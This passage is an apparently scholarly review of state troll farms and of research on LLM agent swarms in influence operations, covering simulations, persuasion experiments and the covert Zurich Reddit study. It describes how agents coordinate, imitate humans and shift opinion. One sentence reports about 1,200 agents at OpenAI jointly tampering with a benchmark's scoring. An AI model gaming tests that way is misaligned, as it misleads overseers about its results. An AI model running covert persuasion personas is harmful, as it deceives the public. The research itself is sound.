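China's government commenters are known as the 50-cent party, after the fee they supposedly earn for each post. *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) analyzed leaked emails from 2013 and 2014 from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district in Jiangxi province. The emails recorded more than 43,000 posts, nearly all by government employees. The researchers extrapolated from this one district to an estimate of 448 million posts a year nationwide. Both figures measure the number of posts, not their effect. The commenters mostly praised the country and rarely argued with critics. They often posted in bursts when protest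 seemed likely, apparently to change the subject.

Di Marco and colleagues simulated how far state-backed networks on Twitter could spread posts. Their data include networks from Cuba, Ecuador and Thailand that mainly addressed people in their own countries. The simulation starts with all of a network's coordinated accounts sharing a post. Each account that shares the post gets one chance, with a probability of 0.3, to pass it on to each account that had retweeted that account in reality. The researchers compared the result with simulations that started from the same number of accounts, chosen either from the core of the retweet network or at random.

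The Cuban and Ecuadorian accounts did very well by this standard, as did those in most of the Iranian campaigns, and some outperformed the core accounts. Networks from Thailand, China and Russia generally did worse. Di Marco and colleagues describe the results as estimates of potential, since the simulation leaves out ranking algorithms and treats every post as equally interesting. The data also cover only the operations' accounts and users who had posted on similar topics, so a high score does not mean a campaign reached the wider public.

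The same evidence is missing for the other domestic networks discussed earlier. Park Geun-hye won South Korea's 2012 presidential election, but her victory is not evidence that the intelligence agents' accounts helped her. In an authoritarian state, even a survey might not show whether the posts had an effect, because people may be afraid to answer honestly and there may be too few people who haven't seen the posts to compare with those who have.

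Domestic networks have advantages that the Internet Research Agency lacked in the United States. Their operators know the language and the local disputes, they can operate for years, and the government behind them can punish critics. A foreign troll farm's weak results are therefore poor evidence of what a government can do at home.

### Attitudes

Eady and colleagues asked their panel for their views on eight issues, such as a wall on the Mexican border, on a scale from 0 to 100. They checked whether people with more Agency posts in their timelines had changed their views more between April and late October. Comparing each person's answers over time removes the effect of fixed traits, such as long-standing party loyalty, but not the effect of other changes during those months. For example, someone who became angrier about immigration that summer might have started following accounts that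 happened to retweet the Agency.

The study found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the Agency's posts and changes in attitudes. The estimates were around 0.05 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ). For 17 of 18 outcomes, the data could rule out an effect above 0.2 standard deviations. That limit is loose, since a field experiment cited in the study found that targeted advertising on political issues shifted views by only about 0.01 standard deviations. The Agency's posts could have been several times as effective as professional advertising without the effect showing up in the panel data.

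*Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes* (Bail, Guay and colleagues, 2019) examined a later phase of the same campaign. The researchers had surveyed 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter at least three times a week, first in October 2017 and again in November. They used a list from Twitter of 4,256 Agency accounts to identify which respondents had interacted with one. Interactions included liking or retweeting an account's posts, as well as less direct contact, such as following someone who mentioned the account.

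The main analysis compared 44 people who first interacted with an Internet Research Agency account between the two surveys with 1,106 who never had. None of the six outcomes, which included dislike of the other party, political ideology, and the number of political accounts people followed, differed significantly between the groups.

With only 44 people in one group, the study would have missed all but large effects. In a simple comparison of groups this size, the standard error, which is the typical error due to chance, is

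√(1/44 + 1/1,106) ≈ 0.15 standard deviations

A study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect that is about 2.8 times its standard error, which here is 0.43 standard deviations. The models that Bail and colleagues used may detect somewhat smaller effects. The team also ran an analysis covering February 2016 to April 2018 with 213 people who had interacted with the accounts, which lowers that figure to about 0.21. This analysis also detected no effect, but it could examine only how liberal or conservative people said they were.

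Twitter had already suspended many Agency accounts by late 2017, cutting the number active on a typical day from about 300 to 100. Even for people who interacted with Agency accounts, those interactions made up just 0.1% of their likes, mentions and retweets.

As in 2016, the campaign mostly reached people with settled views. The strongest predictor of contact was following political accounts mainly from one's own party. Bail and colleagues think this may explain why they found no effect, since people with strong views are hard to push further. If so, the results are weak evidence of how the same posts would affect undecided readers.

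*Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* describes a working paper which found that Twitter users tweeted with a different frequency and tone after the Agency's bots had contacted them. The working paper reports this as a correlation, and people can change how they tweet without changing what they think.

### Votes

Eady and colleagues estimate that the Agency's posts were associated with a change of −0.18 percentage points in Trump's vote in their panel, a tiny shift towards Clinton. The 90% interval runs from −1.15 to 0.78, so the data are compatible with a small effect in either direction. They stress that the estimate is not causal.

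If the top of that interval were correct for every Twitter user, roughly 0.16% of the electorate would have switched to Trump, since about 21% of American adults used Twitter. If all of them had switched from Clinton, Trump's lead would have grown by about 0.33 points. He won Wisconsin by 0.77 points, and Clinton would have needed to win other close states as well. On these figures, the Agency's tweets alone are unlikely to have decided the election, unless they were much more effective in the decisive states. The calculation leaves out Facebook and the hacking of Democratic emails.

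Gorodnichenko and colleagues give much larger estimates in an appendix. They use their timing model to estimate what people would have tweeted on the day before each vote if there had been no bots. They then convert the difference into votes, using the relationship between tweets and votes across British regions and American states.

| | Leave, UK referendum | Trump, US election |
|---|---|---|
| Share of human tweets, actual | 62.76% | 48.09% |
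| Share of human tweets, modelled without bots | 60.69% | 54.13% |
| Vote share associated with each point of tweet share | 0.54 points | 0.60 points |
| Implied effect of bots on vote share | +1.12 points | −3.62 points |

In this model, the US figure shows bots helping Clinton, because tweets supporting her surged in the final days. This contradicts the popular belief that bots helped Trump.

The conversion into votes is the weakest step. Regions with many Leave supporters produce both more Leave tweets and more Leave votes, and a bot that prompts existing supporters to tweet more can raise the tweet share without winning any votes. The British relationship also rests on only 12 regions, and its standard error is about as large as the relationship itself, so the data are compatible with no relationship. The 2018 working-paper version, *Social Media, Sentiment and Public Opinions*, used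 0.85 instead of 0.54 in this step, which gave 1.76 points for Leave. It concluded that bots could "marginally contribute to the outcomes" of both votes, a claim missing from the conclusion of the 2021 paper.

Gorodnichenko and colleagues also looked for active users who tweeted for one side, retweeted a bot from the other, and then tweeted for the bot's side. About 10% of the users they examined in the Brexit sample and 6% in the US sample had done this at least once. One cannot credit the bots with these switches without knowing how many people switch after retweeting another person, or after no retweet at all.

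The large and small estimates cover different accounts, so they do not directly conflict. Eady and colleagues studied accounts run by one Russian organisation, while Gorodnichenko and colleagues studied every account that behaved like a bot, whoever ran it.

A real effect on votes could easily escape detection. Suppose 10% of voters see a campaign and 1% of those change their vote because of it:

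0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001, or 0.1% of voters

If an influence campaign changed the votes of 0.1% of people, it would affect one or two members of a panel of 1,496. If 5% of people switch in each direction during any election campaign, about 150 others in the panel would change their vote for unrelated reasons. Researchers would need a panel of around 87,000 to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Yet if all the affected voters moved from one candidate to the other, the margin would shift by 0.2 points, enough to decide a very close election. Researchers who find no effect in a panel of ordinary size therefore cannot tell whether the influence campaign changed 0.1% of votes or none.

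Research on ordinary campaigning gives some reason to expect troll farms to have small effects. Bail and colleagues cite a review of field experiments in which the average effect of campaign contact on voters was zero. Foreigners posting in a second language should find it even harder to persuade American voters than American professionals do. But ordinary campaigns openly ask for votes, whereas fake accounts pose as fellow citizens, so they may have more influence on what people think others believe.

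### Perceived norms

Studies of real campaigns have hardly measured perceived norms. Neither Eady and colleagues nor Bail and colleagues report asking people how many other Americans they thought held a view, or whether they felt able to voice their own views. The closest measure in either study is how far apart people thought Trump and Clinton stood on the issues, which is a belief about two politicians rather than about the public.

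The weak results for attitudes and votes therefore do not rule out an effect on norms. The tweet counts from the referendum offer a little evidence, because they record what people said in public. If apparent support for Leave had intimidated Remain supporters, they should have tweeted less after a burst of activity by Leave bots. Gorodnichenko and colleagues found almost no change. Leave supporters tweeted more, perhaps because they felt emboldened, or perhaps because they were retweeting slogans they had just seen. Both results cover only a few hours, and people who tweet about a referendum are probably among the hardest to silence.

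An operation could also damage a norm if people believe it succeeded. Eady and colleagues suggest that the Russian campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked. The resulting doubts about the 2016 election may have made people more willing to believe claims of fraud in 2020, which would weaken the norm that losers accept defeat. Their data cannot test this conjecture.

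Bail and colleagues say the most valid test would be to send troll-style messages to real users in an experiment, which would be highly unethical. A platform could learn something without posting anything by removing a known network from some randomly chosen communities a few weeks before others, then surveying both groups about what they thought their neighbours believed and what they felt free to say. This would leave some users exposed to an operation the platform already knew about.

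## How LLM agents coordinate with one another

LLM agents do not need the supervision that a troll farm's paid staff do, but because they are separate programs, something still has to make them work towards the same goal. Nearly all research on how they coordinate uses simulations in which the campaign's accounts and their audience are both software. These simulations can show how agents affect one another, but they are much weaker evidence of how agents would affect people.

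### The parts of a multi-agent system

A language model by itself only continues a text, and it keeps no record of one request when it answers the next. A developer who wants it to run a social media account has to add the rest:

- The persona is a block of text with the account's name, background, views and aims. The software includes it in every request.
- The memory stores what the account has posted and how others responded. The software copies the relevant parts into each request.
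- The action step gives the model a slice of the feed and a list of permitted moves, such as posting, replying, re-sharing, following or staying silent. The model returns one of them.
- A shared channel carries information between agents. It can be a private chat, a common file or simply the public feed.
- Feedback, such as the number of replies and re-shares, goes back into the memory and affects later choices.

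In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a simulated platform that runs this cycle with thousands of agents. At each step, the model selects an action in one request and, if the action needs text, writes it in a second. Ordinary code checks the action against the rules before it reaches the platform.

### Central direction, shared goals and deliberation

Developers can organize the agents in different ways. Under central direction, one component gathers reports and issues instructions. In IO Factory, for example, a "manager" agent with no public account receives summaries of recent activity and sends private guidance to the agents that post. In a campaign with only a shared goal, each agent pursues that goal alone. In group deliberation, the agents exchange proposals and adopt a joint plan.

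Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, compared a shared goal with deliberation and added a condition between the two. They put 50 agents on a simulated platform resembling Twitter, all running on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B model. Ten were campaign agents with instructions to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they had at the start. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles drawn from real Twitter users in the 2020 US election, and half of them leaned towards the campaign's side. Each run lasted 50 steps, and the researchers ran each condition three times:

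- With a common goal, the campaign agents had their task but no information about who else was working on it.
- With teammate awareness, their instructions also listed the names of the other nine.
- With collective decision-making, they also received performance figures every five steps and each made three recommendations. A separate "orchestrator" agent merged these into a ranked list of five strategies.

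| | Common goal | Teammate awareness | Collective decision-making |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of campaign agents' re-shares that went to one another | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Share of their comments that went to one another | 48% | 63% | 65% |
| Share of possible ties among them in use | 74% | 89% | 89% |
| Overlap in the posts they re-shared (0 to 1) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Re-shares per campaign post by simulated users | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
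| Comments per campaign post by simulated users | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Audience diversity (0 to 1) | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

Telling the campaign agents who their teammates were increased coordination within the group nearly as much as deliberation did, on most measures. But even when they weren't told, 82% of their re-shares were of one another's posts. Random choice would have produced about 18%, since 9 of the other 49 agents were teammates. The agents probably recognized their teammates by the hashtag, which at first only an ally could have posted.

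Deliberation may have had too little room to do better, because the ten agents were already using about 80 of the 90 possible one-way ties once they had the names. It is also unclear whether the names alone made the difference, because Orlando and colleagues write that no condition included coordination guidelines, yet in their appendix they describe the teammate prompt as adding "explicit instructions for coordination".

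The effect on the audience was more limited. Simulated users re-shared campaign posts 59% more often under deliberation than with a common goal, but they commented no more often. Audience diversity, a measure of how evenly interactions were spread across users, did not rise either. Over 80% of users on the campaign's side adopted the hashtag within ten exposures, while opponents took much longer. The Internet Research Agency's posts likewise went mainly to people who already agreed with them.

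Orlando and colleagues ran each condition only three times, so they avoid significance tests for several measures. For others, such as the overlap in re-shared posts, they compare pairs of agents and report very small p-values. These tests probably overstate the certainty of the results, because agents in the same run influence one another.

IO Factory does not provide the missing comparison with central direction, because its control runs omit both the manager and the posting agents. The deliberation condition was partly centralized, since the orchestrator wrote the final plan. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to combine local adaptation with periodic updates from a central node, which would make centralized and decentralized coordination harder to distinguish in practice.

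### Agreement without communication

Agents can also act alike without communicating, because copies of one model tend to give similar answers to similar requests. If two agents independently pick from the same list of ten slogans, and each has a 90% chance of picking the first one, they will match at least 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). Two people picking at random would match 10% of the time.

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) found that agents allowed to choose any letter of the alphabet overwhelmingly chose A, even with empty memories.

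In Orlando and colleagues' simulation, too, the campaign agents' posts were very similar before the agents had any information about their teammates. Their average similarity was 0.89, on a scale where 1 means identical, and deliberation raised it only to 0.91. Posts by the simulated users, who ran on the same model, scored about 0.62, so much of the campaign's uniformity must have come from giving ten copies of the model the same job.

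Ten accounts making the same argument in similar words may therefore never have exchanged a message. They may not even have the same operator, since unrelated people who ask the same chatbot for help with a complaint could end up with similar posts. This makes coordination harder to detect. In a simulation, researchers can test for communication by changing what one agent receives and checking whether the others behave differently.

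### Conventions and committed minorities among agents

When agents interact, they can settle on a convention that nobody gave them. Ashery and colleagues showed this with a version of the naming game that Centola and colleagues had run with people. Two agents at a time each chose one of ten letters, and each gained 100 points if they matched or lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's memory covered only its last five encounters, and its instructions did not mention a larger group. Groups of 24 agents still settled on a single letter. Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so within 15 rounds, while the older Llama 2 70B took longer.

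The groups favoured some letters over others. In a version with only Q and M, groups of Llama 3.1 agents favoured M, even though agents with empty memories chose it 50.8% of the time, which is indistinguishable from a coin toss. The bias came from how the model responded to past encounters. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next 85% of the time. When the letters were swapped, an agent chose Q only 45% of the time. Small differences like this give M more successful matches, which fill more memories with M. A developer who tested only the first choices of single agents would have found no bias. An operator's team of agents could presumably drift in the same way, towards wording or positions that the operator never chose.

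Ashery and colleagues then added a committed minority that used the other letter. The share needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter, compared with about a quarter in the human experiment. The 2% figure represents one agent in a Llama 3 group of 48. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the less favoured letter without any committed agents.

Position in the network matters as well. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated up to 100,000 agents playing a similar game. To make this affordable, they replaced live requests with tables of how often Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4 choose each word after a given history. In networks of 10,000 agents where a few had far more connections than the rest, the median share needed to overturn a convention was:

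- 3% if the committed agents held the best-connected positions
- 16% if their positions were random
- 35% if they held the least-connected positions

The 2019 bot simulation also favoured well-connected positions. Schroeder and colleagues, by contrast, suggest that swarms could work from the edges of social networks, where early mobilisation often begins. An operator would have to start there anyway, because new fake accounts have few connections, but in this game starting at the edges takes the most resources.

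Large groups of agents may have trouble agreeing. De Marzo and Castellano (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, found that agents become less likely to follow the majority as a group grows, until coordination is practically impossible. The group size at which this happens rises exponentially with a model's language ability. For the most advanced models they tested, it exceeded the typical size of informal human groups, which they put at 150 to 300.

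### Steering simulated opinion

Other simulations replace arbitrary names with political opinions. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, created 200 simulated users from the histories of people on Reddit. The users discussed four topics for 50 rounds, either alone or with 80 campaign agents that argued against the initial majority. The campaign's position gained ground by very different amounts:

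| Topic and position promoted | Simulated users taking it without the campaign | With the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Against capitalism | 2.0% | 35.2% |
| For Brexit | 8.0% | 29.5% |
| Against abortion | 7.5% | 20.0% |
| Against feminism | 0.0% | 0.5% |

He and colleagues attribute the pattern to the strength of the existing consensus, which they call weak for capitalism and strong for feminism. Their figures do not fit this explanation, since 89% of the simulated users favoured capitalism without the campaign and only 80% favoured feminism. The training of the model that played the users could also explain the difference, but the paper does not identify that model.

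On abortion, campaigns of 5 or 20 agents had no detectable effect, but a campaign of 40 did. The effect could also outlast the campaign. When the researchers withdrew 80 agents after 10 rounds, opposition ended up only 1 point higher than it would have been without them. When they withdrew the agents after 30 rounds, it ended up 5.5 points higher. But 80 agents among 200 users make up 29% of all accounts, a share that few operators could reach outside a small forum.

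The number of accounts may matter less than how many users see their posts. In a smaller test, He and colleagues placed a single campaign agent among 50 simulated users. Opposition to abortion rose from 10% when nobody saw its posts to 43% when everybody did.

*Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (Usman and Williamson, 2026) tested whether four accounts shift opinion more than one when exposure is equal. It ran 448 trials with seven open models from the Qwen, Gemma, Ministral and Granite families. In each trial, 12 simulated users discussed platform policy for six rounds. After the first round, every user saw one campaign post per round, either from a single account or from one of four. Four accounts had no reliable advantage. On a scale from −3 to +3, they moved opinion 0.06 points further than one account among the smaller models and 0.04 points less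 among the larger ones, and neither difference was statistically significant.

This is useful evidence against assuming that coordination persuades by itself, but it is a weak test of synthetic consensus because no user saw two of the four campaign accounts agreeing in the same feed.

How simulated users respond to a crowd also depends on its size. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026), 1,000 agents running on the small model mistral:7b decided whether to share political posts. When 2 of an agent's 10 contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 contacts had shared it, the agent did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post, even though the proportion of contacts was the same. The equations for the conformist and independent-minded towns used only that proportion, so they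 would not capture this difference.

IO Factory moved opinion less, under rules that make the size of the effect hard to interpret. Its main runs set 1,000 campaign agents against 10,000 simulated civilians, all using Google's Gemma 4 31B. Compared with runs without a campaign, trust in Russia and support for eating insects each rose by 0.13 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and trust in public institutions fell by 0.34. These opinions were numbers that a formula updated whenever a civilian encountered a relevant post:

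change = persuasiveness × trust in the source × the civilian's susceptibility × repetition × update rate × direction × confidence

The model rated the post's persuasiveness and direction, along with its own confidence in the reading. The researchers set the update rate, and doubling it would roughly double the change from each post. Olejnik and colleagues say that their results do not estimate real-world persuasion.

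### Moltbook and larger agent teams

Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum meant only for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and gave researchers a chance to observe agents outside a simulation. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) counted about 2.6 million registered agents but found very little mutual influence. Agents' later posts did not become more like their own most upvoted posts, compared with a baseline in which the researchers randomly shuffled the scores. Commenting on a post did not make an agent's own writing more like it either. A few agents were highly influential on any given day, but they were not the same ones from day to day.

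The agents in the laboratory games had instructions to match a partner or promote a candidate, which gave them a reason to adapt. Moltbook's agents had no common task, which may be why they did not adapt. Their failure to adapt is disputed, however. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) mentions research in which agents shifted their content towards what earned upvotes. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) raises the possibility that the interaction was only a superficial imitation of human behaviour online.

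Many of the agents may not have been acting on their own. Li (2026) reports in *The Moltbook Illusion* that a security breach revealed that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents the site then claimed. Moltbook's agents normally wake on a fixed schedule, so Li treated regular gaps between posts as a sign of autonomy and irregular gaps as a sign that a person was prompting the agent. Of the 9,838 agents with enough posts to classify, 15% looked autonomous and 55% looked human-influenced. Timing is an imperfect guide, because an agent can wake on schedule and not post. The study also found that four accounts had written 32% of all comments. Moltbook is therefore poor evidence for or against the idea that agents form societies by themselves.

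Agent teams have grown far beyond the ten agents in Orlando and colleagues' simulation. To test scale, IO Factory ran 10,000 campaign agents among 100,000 simulated civilians. Passaro and colleagues report that in July 2026 about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and organised joint projects to tamper with a benchmark's scoring.

### Which swarm capabilities researchers have demonstrated

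In their *Science* article, Schroeder and colleagues describe five advances that they think matter for influence operations. Each combines something that already works, at least in part, with something they expect. They often hedge when describing what they expect, writing that a single operator "could" run thousands of personas and that swarms "may become increasingly self-optimizing".

| Capability | Demonstrated | Projected |
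|---|---|---|
| Coordination without constant central command | Ten agents supported one another in a simulation by Orlando and colleagues | One operator runs thousands of personas, which develop their own norms and division of labour |
| Mapping networks and entering communities | Campaign agents analysed a simulated population before posting in the work of Olejnik and colleagues | Swarms find vulnerable communities and win followers there with tailored appeals |
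| Passing as human | People identify AI-written text with only 50% to 52% accuracy, according to research cited by He and colleagues | Varied profiles, slang and posting times hide whole networks from detectors |
| Improving through feedback | Simulated agents revised their strategy every five steps using engagement figures | Swarms run millions of small tests and spread the best versions at machine speed |
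| Constant presence | Some agents on Moltbook kept up regular, apparently automatic posting | Swarms stay in human communities for long periods and gradually change their language and identity |

Of the demonstrations in the table, only the one on passing as human tested people's responses.

### Why simulated users are weak evidence about people

Small changes in a simulation's instructions can greatly change its results. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of agents in ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The team includes two of Orlando's co-authors. In each round, a player earns more by betraying the other, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both betray. The researchers described the same persona in different formats. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2, changing from a plain format to a descriptive one cut cooperation from 98% to 23%.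 The largest gap in cooperation between formats was 78 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 8 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

Interaction can magnify this sensitivity. The same change of format moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of only 27 points when its opponents followed a fixed strategy. Ye and colleagues also simulated a social network, where the format of the personas affected whose posts the agents engaged with. If a simulated campaign seems to persuade its audience, a detail like the format of the user profiles may be the reason.

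A simulation with many users also provides less independent evidence than its size suggests. Forty profiles running on one model share that model's habits, so they are closer to one respondent answering under forty names than to forty people. Using several models helps, but those models may have learned from much of the same text. Ashery and colleagues do not treat their agents as stand-ins for people, and warn that any study that does would need extra care because of biases peculiar to language models.

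A further problem for studying political norms is that simulated users usually have no private attitude that could differ from what they express. A simulated user's opinion is usually whatever it posts or a number that a formula updates. The resident who keeps quiet about the housing estate worries about what other parents will think of her, but a simulated user has no friendships at risk, and its instructions may even encourage it to speak up. Baumann and Starnini, for instance, instructed their agents to act like users trying to maximise engagement.

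## Experiments on people who face groups of AI agents

Experiments on people can reveal effects that experiments on simulated users cannot. A single model may change a reader's mind by arguing well, but several accounts that agree may also sway her by their number. Only the second effect depends on synthetic consensus. Researchers have tested single models on tens of thousands of people, but groups of agreeing agents on only a few hundred. None of the experiments described here, including the preregistered ones from 2026, measured a lasting change in a political norm.

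### What one persuasive model can do

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with a model that argued for one side, and rated the statement again. A March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved ratings by 11.8 points compared with a control group. In a follow-up one month after the first experiment, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained.

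The models persuaded people mainly with facts. Models told to supply information moved ratings by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Giving a model information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Petrova (2025), in *AI can change political opinions*, describes similar results from a study by Lin and others in *Nature*, in which chatbots changed people's views of political candidates, often by more than television advertisements do.

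Most people who come across a fake account read a post or two rather than talk with it for nine minutes. The UK experiments included a closer match to this, in which participants only read a 200-word message by GPT-4o. Conversation was 2.9 points, or 41%, more persuasive than the message, so the message alone must have moved ratings by about 7 points. That probably overstates the effect of a fake account's post, since participants were paid to read the message.

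A successor study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition and were given paid time to prepare. AI moved ratings 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In a separate test, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI increased the average gift by 21 pence and professional fundraisers increased it by 7 pence. When the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

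The AI's advantage over people came largely from speed and volume. It replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. A covert operation would have to keep its accounts roughly within those limits for them to pass as human, so it would lose much of this advantage. It might recover some by using more accounts. The slowed-down AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation and the unrestricted one about 37, so three accounts posting at a human pace could supply about as many. The study did not test the use of multiple accounts, and it measured private attitudes and donations, which are weak evidence of what people think others believe.

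### The covert experiment on Reddit

Participants in these studies knew they were taking part in research. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team from the University of Zurich avoided that problem by running undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users. People there post an opinion, invite others to change it, and award a "delta" to any reply that does.

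The team's draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how the accounts worked. For each post, language models wrote 16 possible replies, another model chose the best, and an account posted it, usually after about 15 minutes. A researcher checked every reply. These shares of replies earned a delta:

- 18% when the models also had the author's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, as inferred by another model from past posts
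- 17% when they had only the post
- 9% when a model trained on the forum's past successful comments wrote the reply
- 3% for comments by ordinary users

According to the draft, no user ever raised the suspicion that AI had written the comments.

Nobody on the forum had agreed to take part. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) lists identities the accounts assumed, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The forum banned AI-generated comments, and the researchers admitted breaking that rule. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that their instructions to the models falsely claimed that users had given informed consent. The moderators told users, in a notice reproduced by the AI Incident Database, that they would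 have refused permission if the team had asked.

According to Swissinfo, the university's ethics committee had reviewed the plan in 2024 as one of four tests, of which it was the only one that used AI bots. In 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*, a university spokesperson said that the committee had called the experiment "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but that its decisions were not legally binding. After the moderators complained, the committee formally warned the lead researcher but described the risks as minimal. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands, and the team decided not to publish.

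Apart from the ethical breach, the study's design makes its numbers hard to interpret. The team replied to 1,061 posts but dropped those that were later deleted, leaving 478. If people who disliked a reply were more likely to delete their post, the remaining posts would make the AI look more persuasive than it was. In the worst case, where none of the dropped posts would have produced a delta, the overall success rate would fall from about 15% to under 7%, assuming the three types of reply were equally common. That is still more than twice the human rate, although a fair comparison would have to treat the human comments the same way.

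The human rate is also a poor baseline, because the team randomly assigned posts among the three types of AI reply but not to human repliers. Ordinary users chose which posts to answer, while the software skipped those that needed knowledge of events after 2023. False identities also affect the comparison. Readers take a reply from a supposed abuse survivor as testimony, so its success may be due as much to the false identity as to the argument.

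A delta is also a public concession on a forum that rewards people for conceding. The team did not check whether the posters still held their new views a month later or repeated them to friends. Because each post received only one of the AI replies, the experiment did not test what happens when several fake accounts agree.

### One agent or several with the same arguments

To measure what agreement among speakers adds to their arguments, researchers have to keep the arguments the same and change only the number of speakers. Song, Tan and colleagues did this in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024). Their 93 participants discussed self-driving cars and violent video games in a text chat with one, three or five agents. The arguments were the same for every group size, and groups of three or five agents took turns making them. The agents sided with the participant on one topic and against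 them on the other, and participants knew they were talking to AI.

People who faced three agents that disagreed with them moved 0.51 points towards the agents' view on a six-point scale, while people who faced one such agent moved 0.16 points away from its view. Three agents were more persuasive than one on the topic of video games, but the number of agents made no detectable difference on self-driving cars.

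Five agents did not change opinions significantly more than one did, even though people felt more pressure to agree with them. Song and colleagues suggest that five agents who all disagreed with a person provoked reactance, the urge to resist a perceived limit on one's freedom to choose. That is plausible, but with about 30 people in each group, chance could also explain why three agents had a significant effect and five did not. *The More, The Stronger?* (2025) describes a related experiment in which people discussed two paintings with either one or five agents, and the five had a stronger effect on opinion.

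Participants reported that larger groups of agents made them feel they had to agree, but did not lead them to rely more on the agents' information. One participant compared the experience to "mean girls but with AI". Some of this pressure came from the script, in which a host agent pointed out when the other agents agreed with one another. Two participants said those remarks made them feel left out.

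People reasonably did not treat agreement among the agents as evidence, since five copies of a chatbot are hardly five independent opinions and don't show what people's neighbours think. If an operator instead used fake accounts to pose as those neighbours, and readers believed them, the accounts could change a perceived norm in a way that openly artificial agents cannot. This experiment may therefore understate a covert group's effect. It could also overstate it, because a participant in a chat with five agents cannot scroll past them.

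### Unanimous, divided and converting agents

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, varied how many agents opposed the participant. They put each of 127 people from the UK and the US in a group chat with three agents running on GPT-4o. In one condition, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In another, one agent opposed the participant and two supported them. A third condition started the same way as the second, but one supporter changed sides in the third round and the other in the fourth.

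Everyone discussed one factual statement, such as whether koalas belong to the bear family, and one value judgement, such as whether restaurant customers must always tip. They gave their opinion on a scale from −50 to +50 at the start and after each of four rounds. Lee and Lee analysed both the size of the change, whatever its direction, and the net change. The coefficients of their statistical models imply these averages over the four rounds, in points:

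| Agents opposing the participant | Facts: size of change | Facts: net change towards the opposing side | Values: size of change | Values: net change towards the opposing side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three throughout | 31 | 12 | 11 | 4 |
| One throughout | 24 | 13 | 11 | −2 |
| One, rising to three | 18 | 3 | 11 | −5 |

On questions of fact, people facing unanimous opposition changed their answers the most, and by the last two rounds the difference from each of the other conditions was statistically significant. On value judgements, how the agents were arranged made almost no difference to how much people changed their answers. This fits the contrast between the Skripal comments and the Pittsburgh donations, where other people's opinions seemed to affect beliefs about facts that people could not check more than they affected values. The result on tipping and similar questions is the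 closest to political norms.

The net changes give less support to the idea that unanimity persuades. On factual questions, three opponents produced about the same net change as one, and net change did not differ reliably between conditions. Unanimous agents therefore seem to have made opinions move more without clearly shifting them further toward the agents' side. About 69% of the movement they produced was in their direction, compared with 77% when only one agent opposed. Of the participants facing three opponents, 46% switched sides on a factual question at least once, compared with 26% of those facing one, but a difference of that size could still be due to chance.

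For the first two rounds, people in the conversion condition received the same treatment as people with a single steady opponent, so any difference between the two groups should have been due to chance. Yet the estimated average change in their answers to factual questions was 11 points for one group and 19 for the other after the first round, and 15 and 22 after the second. These gaps of 8 and 7 points are a reason for caution about the 7-point gap between unanimous and single opposition.

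Lee and Lee also had no condition with only one agent, and three opponents had more chances to argue than one did. Song and colleagues' experiment is therefore better evidence about the effect of the number of speakers alone, though it was smaller and had no questions with a correct answer.

### Mixed groups of people and agents

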